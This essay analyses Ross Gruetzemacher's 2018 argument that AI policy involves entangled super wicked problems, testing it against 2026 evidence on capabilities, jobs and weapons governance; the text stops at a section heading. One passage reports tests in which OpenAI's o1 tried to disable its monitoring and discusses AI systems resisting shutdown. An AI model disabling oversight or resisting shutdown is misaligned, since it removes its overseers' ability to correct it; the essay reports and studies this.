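# AI strategy and policy as entangled super wicked problems: Ross Gruetzemacher's 2018 argument

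## What makes a problem wicked or super wicked

*Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (2018) is a short conference paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, then at Auburn University's business school. AI strategy and policy involves deciding what should be done about AI and turning those decisions into rules and institutions. Gruetzemacher argues that it faces several "super wicked" problems, a label policy scholars had devised for climate change. These problems are entangled, so acting on one or neglecting it changes the others. In his view, the gravest is what to do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society scheduled the paper as a ten-minute talk, including questions, in New Orleans on 3 February 2018 (AAAI/ACM, 2018). The paper takes up one page in the proceedings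 (dblp, *AIES 2018*), and the full text is on the conference website. Gruetzemacher calls the analysis preliminary.

### Wicked problems and tame ones

The idea of a wicked problem comes from Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Rittel was already using the phrase in 1967, when the management theorist C. West Churchman put it into print. The standard statement is Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), which grew out of a paper they presented to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1969.

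Rittel and Webber argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is "bound to fail", because science has developed to deal with "tame" problems and social problems are of a different kind. A tame problem can still be hard. A theorem may resist proof for centuries, but mathematicians agree on what it states and what would count as proving it. People lack that agreement in social policy. A society with many groups has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can call a policy correct or false. A planner must attach severe qualifications before calling a policy "optimal".

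Rittel and Webber were writing against planners who confidently treated cities and poverty as engineering problems. *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (2008), by Brian Head, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, describes the background. Other critics had studied the American urban programmes of the late 1960s and concluded that success required more information, clearer goals and better coordination than any government could manage. They advised governments to attempt less. Rittel and Webber's objection was more fundamental, because they thought that even complete information would not resolve the disagreement about values.

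They gave wicked problems ten properties. One of Head's examples, a new freeway meant to relieve a city's traffic congestion, can illustrate all ten.

Three of the properties concern what the problem is. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. It can also be a symptom of another problem. If the problem is traffic congestion, an engineer who thinks the city has too few lanes will build more, and an economist who blames free parking will want to charge for it. A councillor who blames the cost of housing near the city's offices sees congestion as a symptom of a housing problem. They can't settle the disagreement by counting traffic, because each has identified a real cause.

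Four more properties concern solutions. A wicked problem has no stopping rule, so the city's planners never finish solving congestion and stop when they run out of money or patience. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, so commuters may call the freeway good and the people living beside it may call it bad without either group being mistaken. There is no complete list of possible solutions or of permissible ways to carry them out. The planners could choose any mixture of tolls, trains and zoning changes, or do nothing. Lastly, there is no immediate or ultimate test of a solution. The freeway will affect where people live and how far they drive for decades, and a judgment made in its second year may look foolish in its twentieth. Gruetzemacher's table of the properties lists only the lack of an immediate test. This leaves out the harder difficulty, because planners could simply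 wait if the test were only delayed.

The last three properties describe the position of whoever has to act. Every attempt is a "one-shot operation", every wicked problem is essentially unique, and the planner "has no right to be wrong". Once the city has knocked down houses and poured concrete, it cannot easily undo the work, and the freeway that another city built is a doubtful guide to this one. A chemist is not to blame when a hypothesis fails, but a planner whose freeway fails answers to the families who had to move. Gruetzemacher thought this last property important enough to end the paper on it.

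Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems but do not say how many a problem must have. Gruetzemacher describes the properties as an aid to judgement and "not a set of tests", following Camillus's *Strategy as a Wicked Problem* (2008), which applied the idea to company strategy. Camillus adds that wickedness "isn't a degree of difficulty". A firm faces a wicked issue when its usual procedures (gathering more data, defining the issue more sharply, breaking it into smaller pieces) cannot resolve it. This makes the concept flexible, but it also means that two careful people can disagree about whether the same freeway is a wicked problem.

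### Head's three dimensions and Ackoff's mess

Head proposed a simpler method that rates a problem low, moderate or high on three dimensions: how complex and interdependent its parts are, how uncertain the risks and the consequences of acting are, and how much people's values, viewpoints and aims differ. A problem is wicked if it rates high on all three.

Head argues that a high rating for complexity, uncertainty or disagreement alone does not make a problem wicked. Analysts can handle a good deal of complexity by technical means. A large new electronic information system is complex and uncertain, but its owners can agree on what they want and leave the rest to experts. Uncertainty is common throughout social life and sometimes unites people, as when fear of attack from abroad creates wide support for strong central action. A problem becomes wicked when it combines serious disagreement with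 complexity and uncertainty, as with the freeway, where engineers can settle the specifications but the public is still arguing about whether to build it.

Under Head's scheme, if wickedness has no single root cause, it has no single best treatment. The cause someone names also partly determines the remedy they choose. Someone who attributes slow progress on climate change to gaps in the science will ask for more research, while someone who attributes it to clashing viewpoints will ask for mediation. Head still used the three dimensions fourteen years later in *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems* (2022), on the LSE Impact of Social Sciences Blog. The post adds that officials can settle some technical and administrative questions quickly when they agree on the evidence and values hardly conflict.

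Gruetzemacher singles out Head's scheme because it is easier to use than ten properties. Applying it still takes judgement, since Head says that such a mapping should be possible "in principle" but gives no scale for deciding what counts as high. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with Camillus's remark, because ratings of low, moderate and high treat wickedness as a matter of degree, whereas Camillus saw a difference in kind. Gruetzemacher draws on both writers, but the paper's claim that AGI poses a new degree of wickedness depends on Head's version being right.

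Neither list includes much about how several problems behave together, so Gruetzemacher draws on Russell Ackoff, a founder of operations research (the use of mathematical methods to improve how organisations run) who grew disillusioned with the field's narrowness. In 1974 Ackoff called a system of problems a "mess". Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, quote his reasoning that no problem exists in isolation because "every problem interacts with other problems". His main example was city life, with its problems of health, crime, education, transport and racial tension. A city that tackles these one at a time will fail, and may make the whole situation worse.

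The important claim is that piecemeal work can do harm, which Ackoff liked to illustrate with a car. A Hyundai fitted with a Rolls-Royce engine may not run at all, even though the engine is better than the one it replaced, because the car's performance depends on how its parts fit together. Similarly, a freeway department could meet its target for traffic speed while creating more work for the health and housing departments. Ramage and Shipp consider Ackoff's "mess" very close to the wicked problem and find it striking that the two ideas appeared at almost the same time. The common link is Churchman, who had supervised Ackoff's doctorate. The two ideas still differ in emphasis. Rittel and Webber observed that one problem may be a symptom of another, while Ackoff treated the connections themselves as the thing to be managed, which is closer to Gruetzemacher's "entanglement".

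### The four features of a super wicked problem

By the 2000s, the term "wicked" covered too many problems. Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld, who work on environmental policy and politics, introduced "super wicked" in a paper to a convention of the International Studies Association in Chicago. The legal scholar Richard Lazarus, who took up the term in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (2009), dates that paper to 2 March 2007. In their fullest account, *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), Levin and her colleagues write that wicked problems "arguably describe most policy problems". If so, calling a problem wicked does little to help an analyst choose how to work on it. They wanted a narrower class, for which they could show that standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis were the wrong ones, and they derived its four features from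 climate change.

**Time is running out.** Levin and colleagues explain this feature by contrasting climate change with health care in the United States. An effort to introduce universal coverage failed in 1993, but its supporters regrouped, and the issue came back under President Obama with a different result. In ordinary politics, the losers can nearly always try again, and the usual outcome is a compromise. But the atmosphere responds to emissions whatever compromise the parties reach, and at some point the damage becomes too severe to stop or reverse.

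Delay on health care can still do harm. In *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (2021), the same four authors note that defeats on such issues can bring considerable suffering, though it remains possible to try again. Time can also be running out without a single known deadline. The 2012 article cites an estimate, then six years old, that the world had about ten years to bring emissions to a peak. In 2021 the authors still described time as running out, now citing a better than even chance that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2021 and 2040. They mean that each year of delay raises the cost and closes off options.

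**Those seeking to end the problem are also causing it.** Everyone who campaigns against climate change has also added to it by heating a home or driving to work, so the sides are harder to recognise than in disputes over abortion or a military intervention. Levin and colleagues report that American homes produced about 17 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide and passenger vehicles another 20 per cent. Even if people buy efficient cars and cleaner power, many of their daily activities will still cause emissions.

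**No central authority.** No world government can order emissions cuts, so states must cooperate without one. The same difficulty exists within states, where the necessary choices are spread across industries, provinces, cities and households. Carbon markets are fragmented as a result, with one system for the European Union and others that American states and Canadian provinces set up for themselves. Levin and colleagues describe the central authority as "weak or non-existent", so a problem can still qualify if an international body exists. Gruetzemacher's version is stricter and requires that there be no central authority.

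**Policies discount the future irrationally.** People and governments put off action even when they have overwhelming evidence that waiting is dangerous. Levin and colleagues compare them to smokers. A smoker hardly cares whether a cigarette comes in a year or a day later than that, but cares a great deal whether it comes now or tomorrow. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it leads people to abandon sensible plans as the time to act approaches. A smoker who understands this can commit in advance, for example by paying a friend on Monday to hide Thursday's cigarettes.

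Governments have no such friend. They tend to adopt distant targets that cost little at first, and when the date approaches, the short-term costs seem as high as before. At the climate talks in Durban in December 2011, for example, the parties agreed on a plan to negotiate a legal framework that might not have legal force until 2020, after the date by which scientists said emissions had to peak.

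Levin and colleagues say that the fourth feature arises partly from the other three. A government that cannot bind other governments, and whose own voters cause the emissions, has strong reason to wait. Because the features are linked, an analyst who finds all four in a new problem has less than four separate pieces of evidence. Levin and colleagues call the combination a tragedy because people recognise that they need to act soon, but their institutions still favour the present. Their answer, which they named applied forward reasoning, is to look for policies that can gain support and widen their reach over time.

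### Pandemics as a second case

Gruetzemacher wrote in 2018 that climate change was the only widely accepted example of a super wicked problem, but it no longer is. By August 2020, *The coronavirus pandemic as an analogy for future sustainability challenges* had matched the four features to COVID-19. Auld and colleagues, who devised the category, did the same at length in 2021.

The pandemic closely fits some features of a super wicked problem. Time ran out in days or even hours, faster than it does with climate change, and officials had to act when they knew least about the disease. The World Health Organization had no power over national health agencies and could only advise them. People spread the virus through the trade, travel and social contact that they valued and depended on.

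Other features fit the pandemic less closely. A state can close its borders to travellers, so it has more power to act alone against a disease than against greenhouse gases. Discounting also took more than one form. Politicians in Italy and the United States at first resisted advice to lock down, showing the familiar preference for the present. Auld and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, in which governments made strong commitments quickly and gave too little thought to slower harms such as domestic violence during closures. Both are failures to weigh the long term, but only the first is much like the smoker's. The pandemic is good evidence that the category is useful beyond climate change, but it also shows how loosely the fourth feature can be interpreted. Read that loosely, the category may become as broad as that of wicked problems, which it was meant to improve on.

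## The claim that AI poses several entangled problems

Before applying the category to AI, Gruetzemacher sorted AI policy problems into three classes. The top one contains only AGI, because he thought it could transform society on an unprecedented scale. He had in mind a system that could improve itself repeatedly. The middle one contains problems of narrow AI (AI made for particular tasks), such as mass job automation and militarisation. The bottom one contains "ancillary" problems, such as the automation of healthcare systems and algorithmic accountability (whether anyone can explain a computer system's decision, and who is responsible for it).

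Gruetzemacher argues that AGI and the two narrow AI problems each have all four features of a super wicked problem, while ancillary problems are merely wicked. He also argues that the super wicked problems are entangled, so AGI policy is tied to other problems that are each about as hard as climate change. This makes it more wicked than any problem planners have faced before. He supports the claim about the four features with a table of evidence from 2018. Even if that claim is correct, the rest of the argument may not follow.

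### Where accountability belongs

Gruetzemacher set the ancillary problems aside because he thought their effects on society were marginal compared with those of the other two classes. But he also wrote that the order of the classes reflects how entangled the problems are. A problem can do fairly little damage and still affect many other problems, so ranking by damage may give a different order than ranking by entanglement.

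Accountability is a good example of how these problems are entangled. An army has to establish who is responsible when an autonomous drone kills the wrong person. A worker who loses a job on a computer program's recommendation needs to know why, and a government checking a company's claims about AGI safety needs to find out what the system did. All three need records, access and an explanation that someone can check.

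Accountability may be hard to achieve. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, point out that private companies and classified government programmes can keep their decision-making hidden, and that large neural networks may make particular decisions impossible to understand, even where the law is strong and organisations obey it. If progress on accountability helps with drones, jobs and AGI together, it belongs near the top of a ranking by entanglement. A planner with limited money would want to know this, even though accountability could still rank low by direct harm. Gruetzemacher says in his conclusion that he ignored the lowest class of problems for brevity, which is a better reason than its being marginal.

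### Whether entanglement makes AGI a new kind of problem

Gruetzemacher gives two examples of entanglement. In one, militarisation produces tiny drones that are very hard to detect, and someone uses them to spy on AI projects, steal sensitive material and destabilise the work. In the other, automation causes mass unemployment in democracies, and angry voters elect populists. He cites research by Carl Frey and colleagues that suggested a link between automation and the 2016 American presidential election. A new government might nationalise AGI development, take no interest in AI policy or abandon safety agreements its predecessor had ratified.

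Both examples are plausible, but they only show that neglecting a narrow AI problem could make AGI harder to manage. Ackoff's stronger claim about messes was that solving one problem separately can make the others worse. For example, a state might keep its military AI secret to protect it from spies. This makes theft less likely, but also makes it harder for other states to check whether that state is keeping a safety agreement.

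Gruetzemacher concludes that this entanglement may justify a new class of problem, which he suggests calling a "super, super wicked problem". This is the weakest step in the argument. Rittel and Webber had already written that every wicked problem can be a symptom of another, so ordinary wicked problems can be connected too. Climate change is also tied to energy prices, migration, farming and trade. To put AGI in a separate class, he would have to show that its connections are stronger or more numerous than these, and two examples are not enough. He concedes that the name is unimportant, "as may well be the distinction", and keeps only the suggestion that existing theory might need changing.

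One could defend this step on the grounds that time is running out for each of the connected problems. A city can deal with its schools this year and its buses the next, but a government cannot safely take weapons, jobs and AGI in turn if all three have deadlines and nobody knows which will come first. Gruetzemacher comes close to this point when he argues that uncertainty about all three timelines poses a challenge that earlier super wicked problems did not. Climate change already involves uncertain timing, since nobody knows exactly when its damage will become irreversible, but having several uncertain deadlines that affect one another may be new, though he does not develop the idea.

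He also suggests that agreeing on a desirable outcome is a super wicked problem. People have no objective way to choose a single best future for humanity, so he calls this part of the problem intractable. He allows that developers might build an AGI without first defining the outcome, but thinks this would depend on how they specified the system. The disagreement is real, but he doesn't compare it with the four features of super wicked problems, and it fits them poorly. Time is running out to agree on humanity's future mainly because AGI may arrive, and it is hard to see how people who seek agreement also cause the disagreement. It seems better to treat the disagreement as part of the AGI problem. Head had already made disagreement over values one of his three dimensions of wickedness, so listing it as a separate problem risks counting it twice.

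*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025), which matches AGI to all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties, gives a better reason to think AGI is unusual. It applies the "one-shot" property to both regulators and the AGI, since either may make irreversible decisions. Doker uses the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users fed it racist messages, it began to repeat them, and the company shut it down. A more capable system might resist being shut down if shutdown conflicted with its goals. Doker cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model, told to achieve a goal at all costs, tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases.

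Unlike a freeway, which can also have consequences its planners did not expect, an AI system might try to stop people from shutting it down. Leech and colleagues make a similar point when they call AI a technology "which can misuse itself" and say that this makes governing it different from governing other new technologies. This capacity supports the claim of a new degree of wickedness better than entanglement does, because climate change has no equivalent.

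Doker also treats AGI as both a symptom and a cause. Companies pursue it for profit and researchers out of ambition, so it may reproduce the problems those motives already create and add others. Doker reasons similarly that when an AI system discriminates, the prejudice usually comes from the people whose decisions shaped its data, so an engineer who corrects only the output is treating a symptom. This goes further than Gruetzemacher's account, in which the entangled problems are all problems of AI. If Doker is right, some of them are also connected to older problems, such as racism and the pursuit of profit, that AI policy alone could not deal with.

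Some of Doker's matches change the meaning of the original property. Rittel and Webber's "no stopping rule" meant that planners never finish working on a problem. Doker uses it to make a different claim, which may be true, that the technology could keep developing with no natural end and might eventually choose its own goals.

### Whether everyone gains from cooperation

Gruetzemacher thought the most significant difference between AI and climate change was the incentives. He wrote that all stakeholders benefit from cooperation on climate change, but not on AI. He gave no argument for this, but a simple invented game shows when it would be true.

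Suppose two developers each choose whether to race to build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 10. Any racing, by one developer or both, also brings a catastrophe with probability *p*, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. One developer's average payoff is then:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
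|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 10(1 − *p*) | 5(1 − *p*) |

When *p* is below 0.4, both developers expect more if they both race than if they both hold back, because 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 3. An agreement to hold back would then make both worse off, so Gruetzemacher's claim is correct.

When the risk is between 0.4 and 0.7, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. At a risk of 0.5, for example, each developer can expect 3 if both hold back and 2.5 if both race, but a developer who races while the other holds back can expect 5. Without some means of enforcement, neither can trust the other to keep an agreement to hold back. Climate negotiators face a similar difficulty, since every country would like the others to make the emissions cuts.

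Mutual restraint is stable when the risk is above 0.7. At a risk of 0.8, breaking the agreement yields only 2, so a developer who expects the other to hold back will do the same. But a developer who expects the other to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a mutual race is stable too. The two developers now need a way to reassure each other more than a way to punish cheating.

In this game, the difference Gruetzemacher describes between AI and climate change exists only when the risk is fairly low. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If AGI is the gravest problem because it could end in catastrophe, the parties have more to gain from cooperation.

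His claim is stronger if the developers are unequal. Suppose one would win a mutual race nine times in ten. The leader expects 9(1 − *p*) from the race and prefers it to mutual restraint until the risk reaches two thirds. The weaker developer expects at most 1 and prefers mutual restraint at any level of risk, so only the weaker one gains from cooperation when the risk is below two thirds. But climate change also has unequal parties, because a country that depends on selling oil may lose from deep cuts in emissions.

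In the game, a catastrophe is also no worse than losing. If it instead takes 10 from each developer's payoff, mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of 0.35 rather than 0.7. But a developer whose rival is already racing still does better by racing too, if a second racer adds nothing to the risk. The rival has already exposed both of them to the catastrophe, so the developer's expected loss from it is the same whether or not it races.

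*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model of the race to AGI. A loss that falls on all players alike cancels out when each decides whether to move, so they deploy AGI sooner than is best for them jointly. This happens even if each player fully counts its own ruin, because in a two-player race the total loss is twice what each player counts.

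Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more hopeful. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that supporters of racing have misjudged the payoffs, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, and because the first state to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. In terms of the invented game, the risk is higher and the prize smaller than the racers think, which makes mutual restraint easier to keep.

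They accept that racing may make sense for a state that is certain its rival will race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a state can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and offers of cooperation. Whether racing makes sense therefore depends largely on what each side believes about the other, which cannot be determined from the payoffs alone.

None of the four features of a super wicked problem concerns these payoffs. Levin and colleagues deliberately avoided asking whether each party's choices were rational for that party. They began with what scientists said had to happen to the climate, and called it irrational that almost no country had policies to match. They could do this because decision makers broadly agreed on a 2°C limit on warming. AI policy has no similar target, and Gruetzemacher thought agreement on a desirable outcome was out of reach. This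 makes it harder to call a government's AI policy irrational in Levin and colleagues' sense.

### Whether "wicked" is the right word

Doker wrote that nobody had yet applied the theory of wicked problems to AGI, and the article's bibliography lists neither Gruetzemacher nor Levin. So two writers seem to have reached much the same classification independently, seven years apart. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the classification because its criteria are fairly easy to meet.

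Some policy scholars complain that "wicked" has become a fashionable word for any difficult problem. They say few problems have all ten properties of a wicked problem. Doker's article cites an example of the looser usage, the legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that all new technologies pose wicked problems. If Marchant is right, calling AGI wicked doesn't help a regulator distinguish it from gene editing or delivery drones.

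The best reply is to ask which wicked features a problem has, and how strongly, rather than argue over the label. Head, in *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (2019), recommends treating these features as part of a continuum. A regulator could then say that AGI policy involves hard-to-reverse decisions and serious conflicts over values, and choose methods suited to those difficulties. Gruetzemacher's use of the narrower "super wicked" category is also a partial defence, because many difficult problems have no closing window for action. But treating wickedness as a continuum weakens his three classes, because he would need to show how much more wicked AGI is than climate change, and he offers no way to measure that.

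Leech and colleagues raise a different objection. They reviewed ten problems that AI2050, a philanthropic programme, wants researchers to solve by mid-century, and they argue that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of them are not wicked. They separate questions of fact from questions of value. For example, researchers trying to overcome a technical limitation of current AI have agreed ways to test whether they have succeeded.

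Leech and colleagues concede that problems that directly involve human values are better candidates. These include aligning AI with human goals, managing its effects on geopolitics and governing it well. For example, they say a technology that helps informed voters keep democratic control would count as progress only for people who prefer democracy. A ruling elite that wanted to use AI surveillance to avoid accountability would count very different inventions as progress.

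This concession covers most of what Gruetzemacher meant by AI policy. He wrote about what governments and other institutions should do about AI, while the clearest examples of tame problems in the review are scientific and technical. Head adds that planners cannot tame a wicked problem by breaking it into small projects and combining the results. A government could set a precise target for the accuracy of a military drone, and engineers could meet it, without anyone agreeing whether the army should use the drone.

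The objection is stronger against Gruetzemacher's claim about jobs. Leech and colleagues do not include economic disruption among the problems that directly involve values, though Gruetzemacher ranks job automation with climate change. Economists can measure how many people lose work and whether retraining helps them find more. Voters would still disagree about how much the winners owe the losers, as they do about taxes and pensions, but that disagreement would make job automation an ordinary wicked problem. To put it in his middle category, Gruetzemacher needs to show that it has the four features, and especially that time is running out.

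## Testing the four features against AI in 2018 and 2026

Gruetzemacher's case that AGI, job automation and the militarisation of AI are each super wicked rests on twelve short entries in a table. In condensed form, they are:

| Feature | AGI | Job automation | Militarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time is running out** | Most surveyed experts expect AGI within 100 years | 47% of US jobs are at high risk over the next two decades | The US military already uses autonomous drones and spends billions a year on such weapons |
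| **No central authority** | No intergovernmental body works on safe AGI, and private groups coordinate poorly | No intergovernmental body deals specifically with mass automation | No intergovernmental body focuses on it, though states are discussing it at the UN |
| **Those seeking to end it also cause it** | Part of what people spend helps companies profit from AI | Regulation would only hurt a country's economy | States want to perfect the weapons before accepting limits |
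| **Discounting** | People will not delay AI that improves their lives | Consumers and politicians choose short-term benefits | Policymakers pursue strategic benefits without weighing long-term utility |

Several of these entries do not match the feature beside them, whatever has happened since 2018.

### Time and deadlines

Levin and colleagues meant that at some point it will be too late to stop or reverse the problem. Gruetzemacher used a milder version, in which delay makes the problem worse and harder to resolve. Almost any neglected problem, including traffic congestion, meets the milder version, so the stricter one is better to apply.

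By that standard, the survey of AGI experts was poor evidence. An expected arrival date is not a deadline for policy, and a century leaves room to fail several times and try again. American supporters of universal health care did so in less than two decades. A reader in 2018 could conclude from the survey that time was running out only by assuming that AGI's arrival would be irreversible and that policy had to be ready beforehand. Gruetzemacher did stress how uncertain the date was, which helps his case a little, because the majority's forecast of AGI within 100 years allows for its arrival in ten.

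There is now much better evidence about what AI can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizons". Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled professional, mostly by paying people to attempt it. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

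A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do 27 hours of an employee's work. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. The people who set the times also came to the tasks without background, as a new hire would. The November update included tasks that call for more judgement, and the models did worse on them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

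The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier rise less impressive than it looked, but the best models have long since passed that range.

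A more serious objection comes from the companies' own records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to match the models using a composite benchmark score, which critics doubt is suitable for this purpose. But real work is plainly harder for AI than METR's tasks. Even so, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent seven months earlier. The disagreement is mainly about how fast AI is improving.

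AI may also be shortening the time left by speeding up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Mowshowitz concludes that "we are running out of time", but adds that the laboratories could choose to stop.

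That possibility separates AI from the climate. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so past emissions keep warming the planet after a country cuts its own, and scientists can use a temperature limit to calculate when emissions must peak. AI has no agreed limit and no comparable stock of past harm. If every developer stopped tomorrow, the danger from a future AGI would largely stop growing, although nobody could recall the models already released for download. AI may instead have a point of no return, at which someone builds a system that people can no longer correct. AGI would then meet Levin and colleagues' central requirement, that there be no second try. But nobody can calculate when that point would come, and it depends on what developers decide.

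The evidence on jobs does not show that time is running out. Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 per cent, first published in 2013, was the share of jobs at risk of automation, not a forecast of unemployment. About 13 of their 20 years have passed, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, find no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI in American payroll data.

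They do find a gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment for this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

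Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they excluded technology firms and when they controlled for rising interest rates, but shrank when they accounted for education. Some of the gap also opened before generative AI was widely used. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called the diagnosis flawed. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

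Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

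If the most worrying of these studies is right about the cause, delay would do real harm, because a poor start can damage a career for years. But a government that fails to help young workers this year can still adopt training schemes or wage subsidies next year, just as the defeated supporters of health reform could try again. Job automation therefore lacks the feature that Gruetzemacher most needed to show.

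Weapons fall in between. The 2018 entry showed that the technology existed and was being funded. Armies have since gone much further. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that supporters of a treaty point to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. War can spread a weapon quickly. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, describes Russia and Ukraine going from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, though these figures cover all drones, not only autonomous ones.

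Each deployment of an autonomous weapon makes a later ban harder, because generals come to depend on the weapon and other governments get used to it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its cause. But he also traces much of the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. That taboo formed after states had used the weapons on a large scale, so widespread use doesn't always rule out a later ban.

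### Bodies that advise and bodies that compel

Gruetzemacher tested for authority by looking for an intergovernmental body dedicated to each problem, and he found none. Levin and colleagues had asked a harder question, whether anybody controlled the necessary choices. A new UN committee would make his answer out of date without giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous project.

Something close to this has now happened. In 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which established a series of policy dialogues on AI and an International Scientific Panel. The panel first met in July 2026. Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked for the UN advisory body that fed recommendations into the Compact, points out that states committed themselves to bringing their digital laws into line with international law but merely "called on" companies to respect human rights. The panel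 can't make a laboratory delay a model, though it may help governments agree on the evidence, which would matter a good deal.

Most states also remain outside the main international agreements on AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none.

Gruetzemacher noted that military AI already had a forum in 2018. Government experts have met every year since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted a binding agreement. Mills names Russia, the United States and Israel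 as opponents.

The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling its content or legal status. Gruetzemacher's claim about weapons is stronger now than in 2018, because states have had years to use the forum and still have no binding rules.

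Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that want European customers therefore have a strong reason to comply, but the Commission cannot forbid an American or Chinese developer to train a model for use elsewhere.

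National governments also have power over AI. Chesterman's main example is US export controls on advanced chips, which developers need for the most capable systems. But such power can lapse quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed controls on the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of some advanced models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce them. By mid-2026 the Trump administration had arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release, but companies took part voluntarily and the tests were classified. Meanwhile, a small number of firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards.

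For AGI and weapons, central authority is weak enough to meet Levin and colleagues' condition, but Gruetzemacher's stricter condition is harder to defend now that the Commission has its powers. Job automation fits neither condition well. A national government needs no other country's permission to tax those who gain from automation, pay for retraining and support people who lose their jobs. Gruetzemacher thought little could be done to slow automation, and he may have been right, but governments can help the people it harms without slowing it.

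### Who is causing the problem

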